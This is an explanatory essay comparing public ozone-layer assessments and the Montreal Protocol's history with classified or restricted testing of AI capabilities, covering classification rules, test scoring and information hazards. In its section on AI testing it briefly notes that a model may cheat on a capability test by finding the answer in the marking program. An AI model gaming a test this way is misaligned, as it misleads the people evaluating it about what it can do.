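# Open scientific assessment of ozone depletion compared with classified assessment of AI risk

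## How governments learn about a risk: published assessments and classified ones

Governments that want to limit a dangerous technology need an estimate of how dangerous it is. For the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, that estimate has come since 1989 from public reports written by international panels of scientists under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). For advanced artificial intelligence (AI), much of the evidence is in classified tests, intelligence reports and closed briefings, because some governments treat the technology as a matter of national security. In both fields, a government then has to persuade legislators, companies and other countries to act on a danger that most of them cannot observe themselves.

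### The ozone layer and its two treaties

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and ends at about 50. There is so little ozone in the atmosphere that if all of it came down to the surface as a pure gas, it would form a layer about three millimetres thick, according to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023). Even so, it absorbs all of the Sun's most energetic ultraviolet light (UV-C) and most of the next band (UV-B). Where ozone thins, more UV-B reaches the ground. UV-B raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, suppresses the immune system and damages crops.

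Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are manufactured gases that companies used for decades in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They suited those uses partly because they hardly react with anything, and this is also what makes them harmful. As NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* explains, they do not dissolve readily in rain, so they build up in the lower atmosphere until air currents carry them into the stratosphere. (NOAA is the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.) Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

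Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle. A single atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, according to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* Bromine, which comes from fire-extinguishing gases called halons, does similar damage. Over the poles, a faster set of reactions destroys ozone. Winter clouds in the stratosphere convert chlorine into its reactive form, and when sunlight returns in spring, the ozone there can disappear at 2 to 3% a day. The result over Antarctica is the "ozone hole", which scientists reported in 1985. CFCs, halons and similar chemicals are called ozone-depleting substances.

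Governments adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* on 22 March 1985. This framework treaty commits its members to cooperate on research, observation and the exchange of information, but it sets no limit on any chemical. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) added limits on how much each country may produce and consume. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its limit by replacing production with imports. In the protocol's current form, the limit on the main CFCs in developed countries started at the 1986 level, fell to a quarter of that in 1994 and reached zero in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010 to reach zero.

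The treaty also lets its members tighten controls on a chemical it already covers, "based on the assessments" of their expert panels. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every member without new ratification. Larger changes, such as controls on a new group of chemicals, require an amendment. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments* lists five, from London in 1990 to Kigali in 2016.

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which is true of few treaties, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Production and consumption of the controlled substances have fallen by more than 99% (WMO, 2025). The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The most recent measurements are consistent with that projection. The ozone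 deficit in the Antarctic hole peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). However, the deficit varies considerably from year to year with the weather, so one mild season is weak evidence on its own.

### Assessments, studies and intelligence estimates

A scientific assessment is a report for decision-makers in which a panel of experts judges what the published research shows and how certain the findings are. A single study gives one team's measurement or calculation, which may be wrong, and the next study may contradict it. The panel therefore compares the studies and reports which conclusions the evidence as a whole best supports.

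Hundreds of scientists write and review the ozone assessment, which appears every four years. The executive summary of the latest edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is already public, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. NOAA's timetable includes an outside review of the second draft and limits citations to papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026. A reader who doubts a conclusion can therefore look up the evidence for it. However, new results take longer to enter the assessment, because the panel cannot use them before they are published.

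An intelligence estimate is also a collective judgement for decision-makers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the National Intelligence Estimate as the most authoritative kind in the United States. Analysts from several agencies draft the text. Agency representatives then review it line by line and attach a confidence level to each main judgement, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*.

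*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets strict rules for intelligence assessments. It defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. It also requires analysts to weigh rival explanations and to separate what their sources reported from what they infer. But it does not define "high" or "moderate" confidence, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies disagreed about what each level requires.

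An estimate differs from an assessment mainly in its evidence. An estimate may rest on an intercepted message or a human informant, and its readers are told how reliable the source is but cannot examine it. Most people never see the estimate, though governments sometimes publish part of one. In December 2007 the US government released the key judgements of an estimate on Iran, the first of which was, "with high confidence", that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* recounts the uproar that followed. The public could argue about the conclusion but did not have the intelligence behind it.

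An intelligence assessment can also draw on published science. For the National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021), analysts took temperature projections from federal science agencies and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, then judged how warming might affect diplomacy and conflict. They reported the scientists' high confidence in the global temperature projections, but only low to moderate confidence in their own view of the security effects. All 18 US intelligence bodies agreed to the findings, according to ODNI (2021). Anyone can check the climate science in the estimate, but readers have to trust the analysts on the geopolitics.

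### How classification works

A government classifies information when it judges that release would harm national security. The law then restricts the information to cleared people with a need to know. US presidents usually set the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) gave the power to classify to the president, the vice president, agency heads and the officials they delegate it to. They must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the information must belong to one of eight categories. These include weapons, intelligence sources, weaknesses in infrastructure, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which is broad enough to cover many tests of AI.

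The classification level depends on the expected harm. "Confidential" is for information whose release would cause damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A person can read the information only if they have a clearance (an agency's finding that they are eligible), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance for nuclear work therefore cannot see the results of a classified AI test without a need to know them. The information stays classified for ten years unless an official sets a different period, which can be up to 25 years. Even after ten years, the test results for an AI model will usually no longer be of interest.

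When only a small part of a document is secret, the order requires officials to move that part into a classified addendum whenever practicable. The public then gets the main text, which is better than nothing, but outside readers cannot tell how far the published conclusions depend on the addendum.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, to spare anyone embarrassment or to restrain competition. Basic research with no clear link to national security must stay open. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, officials should not classify the information, but this rule doesn't give anyone a right to enforce it in court. People who already have access can challenge a classification internally, and members of the public can ask for a review. A panel of senior executive branch officials decides final appeals. An agency may also decline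 to say whether a record exists if its existence is itself classified.

A document can stay out of public view without being classified, for two other reasons. The first is commercial confidentiality. The classification order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own test results normally fall outside it. The company keeps them private through contracts with its staff and testers, and can publish them whenever it chooses. The second is that an agency may finish an unclassified report and not release it. A legislator needs no clearance to read that report, and a journalist can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, though the Act has exemptions. Classification and these two kinds of secrecy each have a different remedy, even though the result may be the same for a member of the public who wants to see the evidence.

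### What a test of an AI model involves

Developers and governments test whether AI models can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. The testers give a model tasks with results they can check and count how often it succeeds.

Suppose testers set up a practice computer with no real data on it and put a file containing a random word behind a weak password. They give the model one hour and access to a second machine on the same network. An attempt succeeds if the model reports the right word. A model that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts scores 20%.

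The same result can look very different under another scoring rule. Some testers count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. A model with a 20% chance on each independent try has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing. The 89% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20% figure to someone who needs the task done the first time. Scores also depend on the time and tools that the testers allow, and on whether the company has switched off its safeguards for the test. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not bring out its full ability. A high score may mean that the model cheated, for example by finding the answer in the marking program. A research post by CAISI, the US testing centre, discusses cheating on such tests.

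An outsider can learn little from a score without knowing the tasks and the test conditions. But if the tasks are published, later models may learn the answers in training, which ruins the test. And when a task involves a real attack or a real pathogen, a full account of what worked is useful to attackers. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, and it is the strongest reason for keeping some tests secret. This risk has been small in ozone science, because knowing how fast chlorine reacts with ozone does not help anyone carry out an attack.

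CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026, is part of the Commerce Department. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from the department's standards institute, NIST, CAISSI's remit covers "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. A White House order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced models. A restricted evaluation is any test whose methods or results the public cannot see, whether because of classification, a contract or the tester's choice, so an unclassified test can also be restricted.

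### Three questions for comparing the cases

Three questions help in comparing ozone and AI, one case at a time:

Published and classified assessments of a risk can be compared by asking whether outsiders and rival states can reach a shared estimate of the risk, whether the public and legislators can check that estimate, and whether other governments have reason to believe it.

An assessment may convince some audiences but not others. A close ally that receives a classified test result may have good reason to believe it, while voters in both countries cannot check it. This could happen in practice, because the US order allows agencies to pass classified information to foreign governments under set conditions. A government could also publish all its evidence and still fail to convince a rival that was unable to repeat the measurements.

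Ozone and AI risk differ most in how freely outsiders can take measurements. Anyone can sample the air. Small balloons carry ozone sensors to above 30 kilometres, ground stations measure from below, and satellites cover nearly the whole globe every day. No company or government can stop a laboratory in another country from measuring the atmosphere there. Somebody still has to pay for the instruments, however, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

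Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually run on computers that their developers control, so the developers decide who may test them. CAISI works with companies through voluntary agreements. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone with enough computing power can download the trained parameters and test them. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. CAISI has since assessed it, and a laboratory in any other country could do the same.

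## The dispute over whether ozone was falling, 1985 to 1988

In the early 1980s, governments could consult several reports on whether CFCs were harming the ozone layer. The US National Academy of Sciences published one every two years, Britain's Department of the Environment had written two, and the European Commission had issued an evaluation in 1981. UNEP used short summaries that a small group of scientists wrote at a one-week meeting. WMO and three US agencies had also sponsored a longer international report, published in 1982. *Introduction and Science Summary*, by Cox, Wofsy and colleagues, describes these earlier reports as generally narrower in scope and international participation than the one it introduces, WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*.

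Seven bodies sponsored the new assessment: NASA, NOAA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed. The United States and the European Community were on opposite sides in the talks about controlling CFCs, so it helped that both had sponsored the same account of the science. The Soviet Union was not among the 11 countries, and the authors had too little information about CFC emissions from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

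The authors drafted their chapters at more than 30 small meetings between November 1984 and May 1985. In July, 32 people met at Les Diablerets in Switzerland to criticise the drafts. Nineteen of them were chapter chairs, which made the review less independent, although eight senior scientists who were not chairs also took part. The finished report filled three volumes, and anyone could request a copy from offices in Geneva, Brussels, Munich, Nairobi or the United States.

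The assessment predicted future ozone loss but found no clear sign that it had begun. The simpler computer models predicted that total ozone would eventually fall by 5 to 8% if industry kept releasing the two main CFCs at the 1980 rate. More detailed models gave a global average loss of about 9%, with 4% in the tropics and 14% near the poles. One calculation that allowed for uncertainty in the chemistry gave a loss of 5.7%, plus or minus 5.4 percentage points. Cox and colleagues reported that measurements gave little support for a statistically significant global trend between 1970 and 1983. They also reported that spring ozone over Antarctica seemed to have decreased considerably since about 1968, and that scientists were still analysing this.

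### Two reports of large losses

In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone had fallen steeply over Halley Bay, a British Antarctic station that had measured ozone from the ground since the 1950s. No model had predicted the fall. By 1987, total ozone overhead in the Antarctic spring had dropped by more than half, and 95% had gone at some places between 15 and 20 kilometres up, according to Watson, Albritton and colleagues in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later international report. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others thought a natural change in atmospheric circulation could explain part or all of the loss.

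Also in 1985, a second report gave satellite measurements for the whole globe. Total ozone appeared to have fallen by about 1% a year since 1979, and ozone near 50 kilometres by about 3% a year. These declines were far larger than expected. Most models gave a fall of no more than 2% between 30 and 60 degrees north over the entire period from 1969 to 1986, even in winter. Ground instruments showed a smaller decline than the satellite did. Either the models left out something important or the satellite measurements were wrong.

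In October 1986 NASA and four partners, including WMO and UNEP, formed the Ozone Trends Panel to find out whether ozone was falling. Robert Watson of NASA chaired it, and more than 100 scientists from 12 countries took part. The panel reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data, whereas most earlier reviews had summarised published papers. Sherwood Rowland, who had warned with Mario Molina in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, chaired the chapter on total ozone. His co-authors included Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, which made CFCs. Readers who suspected either man of bias could at least see that the other had worked on the same chapter.

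### Why the instruments disagreed

The standard ground instrument was the Dobson spectrophotometer, which the British physicist G.M.B. Dobson developed in the 1920s. It compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The more ozone there is overhead, the weaker the first becomes relative to the second. Leaving aside the light that air and dust scatter, the amount of ozone X is:

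X = [log(F₀/F₀′) − log(F/F′)] / [(α − α′)μ]

F and F′ are the intensities at the ground of the strongly and weakly absorbed wavelengths, and F₀ and F₀′ are their intensities above the atmosphere. The α terms give how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength, and μ is the length of the sunlight's path through the atmosphere relative to a vertical path.

For one common pair of wavelengths, α − α′ is 1.748. With the Sun overhead and a typical ozone layer (equivalent to three millimetres of pure ozone), ozone reduces the ratio F/F′ by a factor of about 3.3. A 1% loss of ozone changes that ratio by only about 1.2%. To detect such a loss over 20 years, operators therefore have to keep an instrument stable to within about 1% throughout.

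Many stations had not managed this. Measuring F₀/F₀′ directly would require an instrument above the atmosphere, so operators estimate the ratio from readings taken with the Sun at different heights. An error in the estimate produces an ozone error that varies with the season. Rowland, Angell and colleagues found in *Trends in Total Column Ozone Measurements* that before 1974 stations had calibrated their instruments at irregular times and independently of each other, and that some readings could be wrong by as much as 10%. When a station recalibrated, its figures could change abruptly. Stations were supposed to correct their earlier readings, but few had the staff to do so. The world ozone data centre in Toronto published whatever the stations sent, because the rules of the international data centres gave only the station the authority to change its record.

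Some stations had poor data. Singapore's readings drifted down from 1980 to 1983 and then settled about 7% too low. At Aarhus in Denmark, none of the readings in the comparison came from direct sunlight, which gives the most accurate results. At Toronto, readings from the sky, which operators take when they can't see the Sun, were about 10% higher than those from direct sunlight.

The satellite had a different fault. NASA launched Nimbus-7 in October 1978 with two ozone instruments, TOMS and SBUV. They measured the ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scattered back to space and divided it by the intensity of the incoming sunlight. To measure the sunlight, the instruments viewed an aluminium diffuser plate that the satellite exposed to the Sun once a week. Over the years the sunlight damaged the plate.

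An equal loss of reflectivity at both wavelengths would not have mattered much, because the calculation uses the ratio between them. But if the plate loses more at the shorter wavelength, the Sun appears too weak there. Too much of the short-wave light then seems to return from the atmosphere, and the calculation gives too little ozone. NASA's data processing included a correction for this, but Watson and colleagues concluded that it rested on "unjustified and incorrect assumptions" about the plate. Because TOMS and SBUV shared the plate, agreement between them was not independent evidence that the ozone loss was real.

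### How the panel corrected the records

The panel had satellite and ground station measurements, both flawed, and no perfect set to check them against. It could still make progress because the errors differed. The satellite's readings drifted slowly and in the same way everywhere, while a ground station's errors usually appeared suddenly and affected only that station.

The first step was to use the satellite to find faults in the ground stations' readings. Nimbus-7 passed near every station daily, and its drift over a few days was negligible. If one station's readings suddenly shifted relative to the satellite's and the other stations' did not, the fault was almost certainly at that station. At Huancayo in Peru, for example, the readings dropped sharply in October 1982, when the station recalibrated its instrument.

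For the years before 1978, the panel compared neighbouring stations. New Delhi read about 15 Dobson units lower than Varanasi in the early 1970s and about 15 units higher after 1977. This shift, roughly 10% of the world average of about 300 units, suggested that the calibration of at least one of the instruments had changed. The panel also used temperatures in the lower stratosphere, which tend to rise and fall with ozone.

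The panel used these comparisons only to decide which stations and dates to check. It then asked each station whether it had recalibrated at that time, and by how much. Rowland and colleagues say they revised a record only when they had information about how the station had operated its instrument. Without this safeguard, they could have adjusted outlying records until the whole network agreed.

The panel corrected monthly averages, which was quicker than correcting each daily reading. It tested this method on data from Belsk, Poland, where the staff had already corrected each reading. The panel's corrected averages were much closer to the staff's revised figures than the original data were, though they did not match exactly. The staff's revision had also changed the trend at Belsk from a rise in ozone to a fall.

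Finally, the panel used the ground network to measure the satellite's drift. Daily comparisons with 92 stations from November 1978 to December 1985 showed that the satellite readings had fallen by about 3.5% relative to the ground readings. An increase in ozone near the surface, which the satellite detects poorly, could explain only a small part of this drop. The panel attributed most of it to the plate and adjusted the satellite data to match the ground stations.

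After the adjustment, the satellite no longer provided independent evidence of the long-term trend, so the evidence came almost entirely from the ground network. The calibration of nearly all the Dobson instruments in that network traced back to a single American instrument, No. 83. Rowland and colleagues acknowledged this dependence, reviewed No. 83's calibrations at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1972 and found no problem. By 1991 scientists had a satellite record that they could calibrate without the ground stations, and it too showed ozone falling in the northern winter.

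The network included countries on both sides of the Cold War. In 1977 the Soviet Union, East Germany, India and Egypt were among the countries that had their regional reference instruments compared with No. 83, most of them at a meeting in Colorado. The Soviet Union also ran more than 40 stations with its own simpler instrument and published data from many of them. A Soviet scientist who distrusted NASA could therefore check the American figures against measurements that NASA had not made.

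### What the panel found

The large satellite trend did not survive, but a smaller loss did. For latitudes between 30 and 64 degrees north, Watson and colleagues reported that average ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986, after allowing for the 11-year solar cycle and a natural wind cycle of about two years. For December to March the fall was 2.3 to 6.2%. The winter range comes from differences between latitudes, as the estimates in Rowland and colleagues show:

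| Latitude | Change in winter (December to March) | Change in summer (May to August) |
|---|---|---|
| 53–64°N | −6.2 ± 1.5% | −0.2 ± 0.8% |
| 40–52°N | −4.7 ± 1.5% | −1.9 ± 0.7% |
| 30–39°N | −2.3 ± 1.3% | −1.9 ± 0.8% |

The changes cover 1970 through 1986, and the margins are one standard error. The winter losses in the two northern bands are more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The summer figure for the far north is indistinguishable from zero.

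The split by season also helps explain why earlier studies had found so little loss. The older method assumed that ozone changed at the same rate all year, and it gave less weight to winter readings because they vary more from year to year. Losses were largest in winter, so the method underestimated the yearly loss. In the northernmost band, it gave a loss of 0.14 Dobson units a year, while averaging the separate trends for the 12 months gave 0.52.

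A single natural event might also have caused the decline, such as the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón or the strong El Niño that followed in 1982 and 1983. To test this, the panel repeated its analysis on data ending in each year from 1980 to 1986. It found that the winter decline north of 40 degrees had begun before the eruption.

The evidence was weaker elsewhere. Good Dobson records were too few to establish a trend in the tropics or in the Southern Hemisphere outside Antarctica. Soviet stations in Europe and Siberia showed losses in autumn and late spring but little in January and February, and those in the Soviet Far East showed no pattern. The corrected satellite data showed a fall of 2 to 3% between 53°S and 53°N from 1978 to 1985, but the decline in the Sun's output over those years should by itself have reduced ozone by 0.7 to 2%.

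Watson and colleagues wrote that the northern losses might be due "wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases. They were much firmer about Antarctica, where they held that the weight of evidence strongly pointed to man-made chlorine as the cause.

### The treaty came first

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the panel had finished its work and before anyone had established what caused the Antarctic hole. The negotiators largely set the hole aside. According to WMO, the talks were based on assessments that WMO and UNEP had coordinated. The latest of these had predicted a gradual global loss of ozone but had not found one in the measurements. Climate Institute's *U.S. Follows Mexico, Ratifies Ozone Treaty* (1988) reported that the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, called the treaty historic partly because nations were trying to control a major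 industry before it had damaged health and the environment.

In August and September 1987, a NASA-led expedition flew two research aircraft on 25 missions over Antarctica. On the day the Montreal Protocol was signed, one of them flew from Punta Arenas in Chile into the ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide, the molecule that forms when chlorine attacks ozone, at about 500 times its normal level. Ozone dropped sharply in the same air. Zurer (1988), in *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*, wrote that this ended the argument, and that scientists who had favoured a natural explanation a year earlier now accepted the chlorine one. She added that a 1986 expedition had already collected the key data, though many sceptics had not found them sufficient.

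American legislators had followed the dispute in public. In June 1986 Senator John Chafee chaired two days of open hearings on ozone and the greenhouse effect, where Watson and other scientists testified. The Climate Institute, an environmental group that gave Chafee an award, credited the hearings with helping to build the consensus behind the treaty. The institute was sympathetic to Chafee, and the effect of the hearings is hard to separate from that of other events at the time.

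Open testimony also gave critics something to attack. After witnesses told Congress in March 1987 that melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, had increased by 83% in seven years, press reports implied that ozone loss was to blame. The physicist Fred Singer objected in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *Ozone Scare Generates Much Heat, Little Light* (Singer, 1987), warning that the new alarm could be as misleading as the one that had led Congress to cancel a supersonic airliner in 1971. He had reason to complain about the implied link to melanoma, since the 1985 assessment, which anyone with a copy could check, had found no significant global ozone loss that could have caused such an increase.

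### The summary and the full report

The US Senate approved ratification of the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988. Watson presented the panel's findings at a press conference the next day, so the senators had voted without them. The panel released only an executive summary at first. NASA later printed chapter summaries in a report to Congress, but the full text took longer. The total ozone chapter in the full text includes a note on satellite data up to October 1988, so readers waited at least seven months for the final version.

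During that time, outsiders had the panel's conclusions but not the detailed corrections behind them. Some of the panel's caution was also lost. Zurer reported that ozone had shrunk worldwide by about 2.5% in a decade "even after accounting for natural variability". In the full report, the allowance for the solar cycle applied to the northern ground measurements, and the Sun was still a likely cause of part of the global fall.

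The sharpest public criticism was of the corrections to the Dobson data. At a workshop in Colorado in May 1988, Wayne Evans of Canada's Atmospheric Environment Service said changing the data was "politically unacceptable and scientifically unacceptable". He had a point about procedure, because the right to revise a station's record belonged to that station. The full report was still unpublished, so other scientists at the workshop could not easily judge whether the changes were sound.

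In their chapter of the full report, Rowland and colleagues described each type of correction and printed month-by-month ozone values for 31 stations, from Leningrad to Samoa. They called these values "provisionally revised", marked the stations whose records needed further work, and said they hoped station staff would replace the figures with their own. Staff in East and West Germany, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, India and the United States had already begun reviewing their records. The chapter also answers the most damaging version of Evans's complaint, that the panel had created the trend by changing the data. The original published figures also showed a decline north of 40 degrees, strongest in winter.

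By then the summary had already influenced industry and government. DuPont, which had refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, reversed its position within weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September 1988 Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, cited the panel when he called for going beyond the Montreal Protocol. Both acted before most scientists could examine the revised data, so they relied on the panel's reputation and on the number of countries and institutions behind it.

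UNEP was also reconsidering the treaty. The atmosphere contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine in 1988. Peter Usher, who managed a UNEP assessment programme, told Zurer that the figure would rise to 6 or 7 even if every country kept to the agreed limits. Repairing the Antarctic hole would take an almost total ban. UNEP therefore decided to bring the treaty's first scientific review forward from 1990 to 1989.

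## The treaty's assessment panels and the tightening of controls, 1989 to 1999

The 1989 review was the first under Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, which requires member governments to reassess the treaty's controls at least every four years. At least a year before each review, the governments convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they examine. The panels report to all members through the treaty's secretariat. Members can tighten the controls only on the basis of these assessments.

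Four panels reported in 1989. Governments merged two of them the next year, leaving the three panels that exist today. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the damage that extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel judges whether industry can do without a chemical, how soon and at what cost. Technical options committees, each responsible for a group of uses such as refrigeration or foams, do much of this third panel's work.

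### Who writes the scientific assessment

The scientific panel has four co-chairs. For the 2026 edition, NOAA lists Lucy Carpenter of the University of York, David Fahey of NOAA, Kenneth Jucks of NASA and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda. The co-chairs and a steering committee choose lead authors after asking governments and other scientists for suggestions, and the lead authors assemble their chapter teams. Authors serve as individual experts, and no government has to approve their text.

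Two of the four co-chairs work for the US government, and American agencies have sponsored every edition, so a sceptical government might reasonably worry about American influence. But Andreas Engel in Germany, Sunyoung Park in South Korea and Bo Yao in China led the 2026 chapter on emissions, which is the chapter most likely to embarrass a particular country.

NOAA published the timetable for the 2026 edition, which took more than two years:

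| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Scientists comment on a discussion paper; the panel appoints lead authors and review editors |
| January–February 2025 | Lead authors assemble chapter teams |
| April 2025 | Authors submit rough drafts and meet the steering committee in York |
| September–October 2025 | Outside experts review the first full drafts |
| November–December 2025 | Authors and review editors work through the comments |
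| January–March 2026 | Authors submit second drafts; the steering committee reviews them |
| April 2026 | Outside experts review the second drafts |
| 20–24 July 2026 | The panel meets in Geneva to review the executive summary |
| September 2026 | The summary goes to the treaty's secretariat |
| 31 December 2026 | The full report goes to the secretariat |

The review editor for a chapter checks that its authors have dealt with the reviewers' comments. This is an improvement on 1985, when chapter chairs made up most of the review meeting. The summary is still released first, which remains a problem, although the gap is now about three months and the summary includes a digest of every chapter. Between editions, the co-chairs bring urgent findings to the members' meetings, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026).

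### What the latest assessments cover

The 2026 executive summary is 55 pages long and covers subjects including trends in ozone-depleting substances, the state of the ozone layer and the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles at high altitude. The most recent complete assessment is the 2022 edition. WMO notes that that edition's projected recovery dates assume current policies stay in place.

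The 2022 edition also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cuts HFC use, would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The 2022 assessment found that emissions of feedstocks, the chemicals that factories convert into other products, were larger than expected. The Montreal Protocol subtracts feedstocks from a country's production figure, so its limits do not apply to them. Negotiators had assumed that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026),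 feedstocks and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and said that long-term recovery was still on track.

### Adjustments and amendments

Article 2(9) sets out how members adopt an adjustment. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Members then try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, and it binds even those that voted against it. In practice, members have always reached consensus.

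Under the original voting rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest users could block a change. Members replaced that condition with the two separate majorities in 1990, as the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* shows. This gave developing countries a veto as a group, which made it safer for them to join a treaty whose limits could change after they signed.

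An amendment, by contrast, binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The treaty puts pressure on countries that hold back by treating them as non-members for trade in any chemical whose controls they have not accepted. Other members must then stop trading that chemical with them.

In London in 1990, governments used an adjustment to set an end date for CFCs and halons, and an amendment to extend the treaty's controls to carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and some less common CFCs.

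### Why the 1987 cuts were too small

The original Montreal Protocol would have halved developed countries' consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. That sounds like a large cut, but the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising. A calculation called chlorine loading shows why. For each gas, multiply its concentration by the number of chlorine atoms in the molecule, then add up the results. With rounded concentrations for about 1988, in parts per trillion (ppt):

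| Gas | Concentration | Chlorine atoms | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 240 | 3 | 720 |
| CFC-12 | 440 | 2 | 880 |
| CFC-113 | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 105 | 4 | 420 |
| Methyl chloroform | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| HCFC-22 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Methyl chloride (mostly natural) | 550 | 1 | 550 |
| **Total** | | | **3,190** |

The total is about 3.2 parts per billion. The three CFCs, which the 1987 limits covered, account for 56% of it. Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and HCFC-22, which the limits did not cover, account for another 27%.

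Bromine needs a separate term because, although there is far less of it, each atom destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. Halons and methyl bromide, a pesticide that also has natural sources, supplied about 13 ppt of bromine. Multiplying by 60 gives 780 ppt, which raises the total to about 4.0 parts per billion of "equivalent chlorine". This is a simplification, because some of these gases break down faster than others in the stratosphere, but it is good enough to compare policies.

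The next step is to see how the total changes. The concentration C of a gas rises with emissions E and falls as the atmosphere destroys it:

dC/dt = E − C/τ

Here τ is the average lifetime of the gas, about 100 years for CFC-12. In the late 1980s industry released roughly 450,000 tonnes of CFC-12 a year, enough to raise its atmospheric concentration by 21 ppt. The atmosphere destroyed about 1% of the existing gas a year, or 4.4 ppt, so the concentration was rising by about 17 ppt a year.

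If every country had immediately halved its emissions, new emissions would still have added 10.5 ppt a year while the atmosphere removed only 4.4, so the concentration would have kept rising, at first by about 6 ppt a year. It would have reached about 680 ppt after 50 years and eventually leveled off at 1,050 ppt (10.5 × 100), well over twice the 1988 figure. Countries would have had to cut emissions by nearly 80% just to stop the rise.

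This example makes the 1987 agreement look stronger than it was. The cuts were to come in stages over a decade, developing countries could delay them by ten years, and halons faced only a freeze. Old refrigerators and foams would also keep leaking after production fell. These factors help explain why UNEP expected chlorine to reach 6 or 7 parts per billion even with full compliance.

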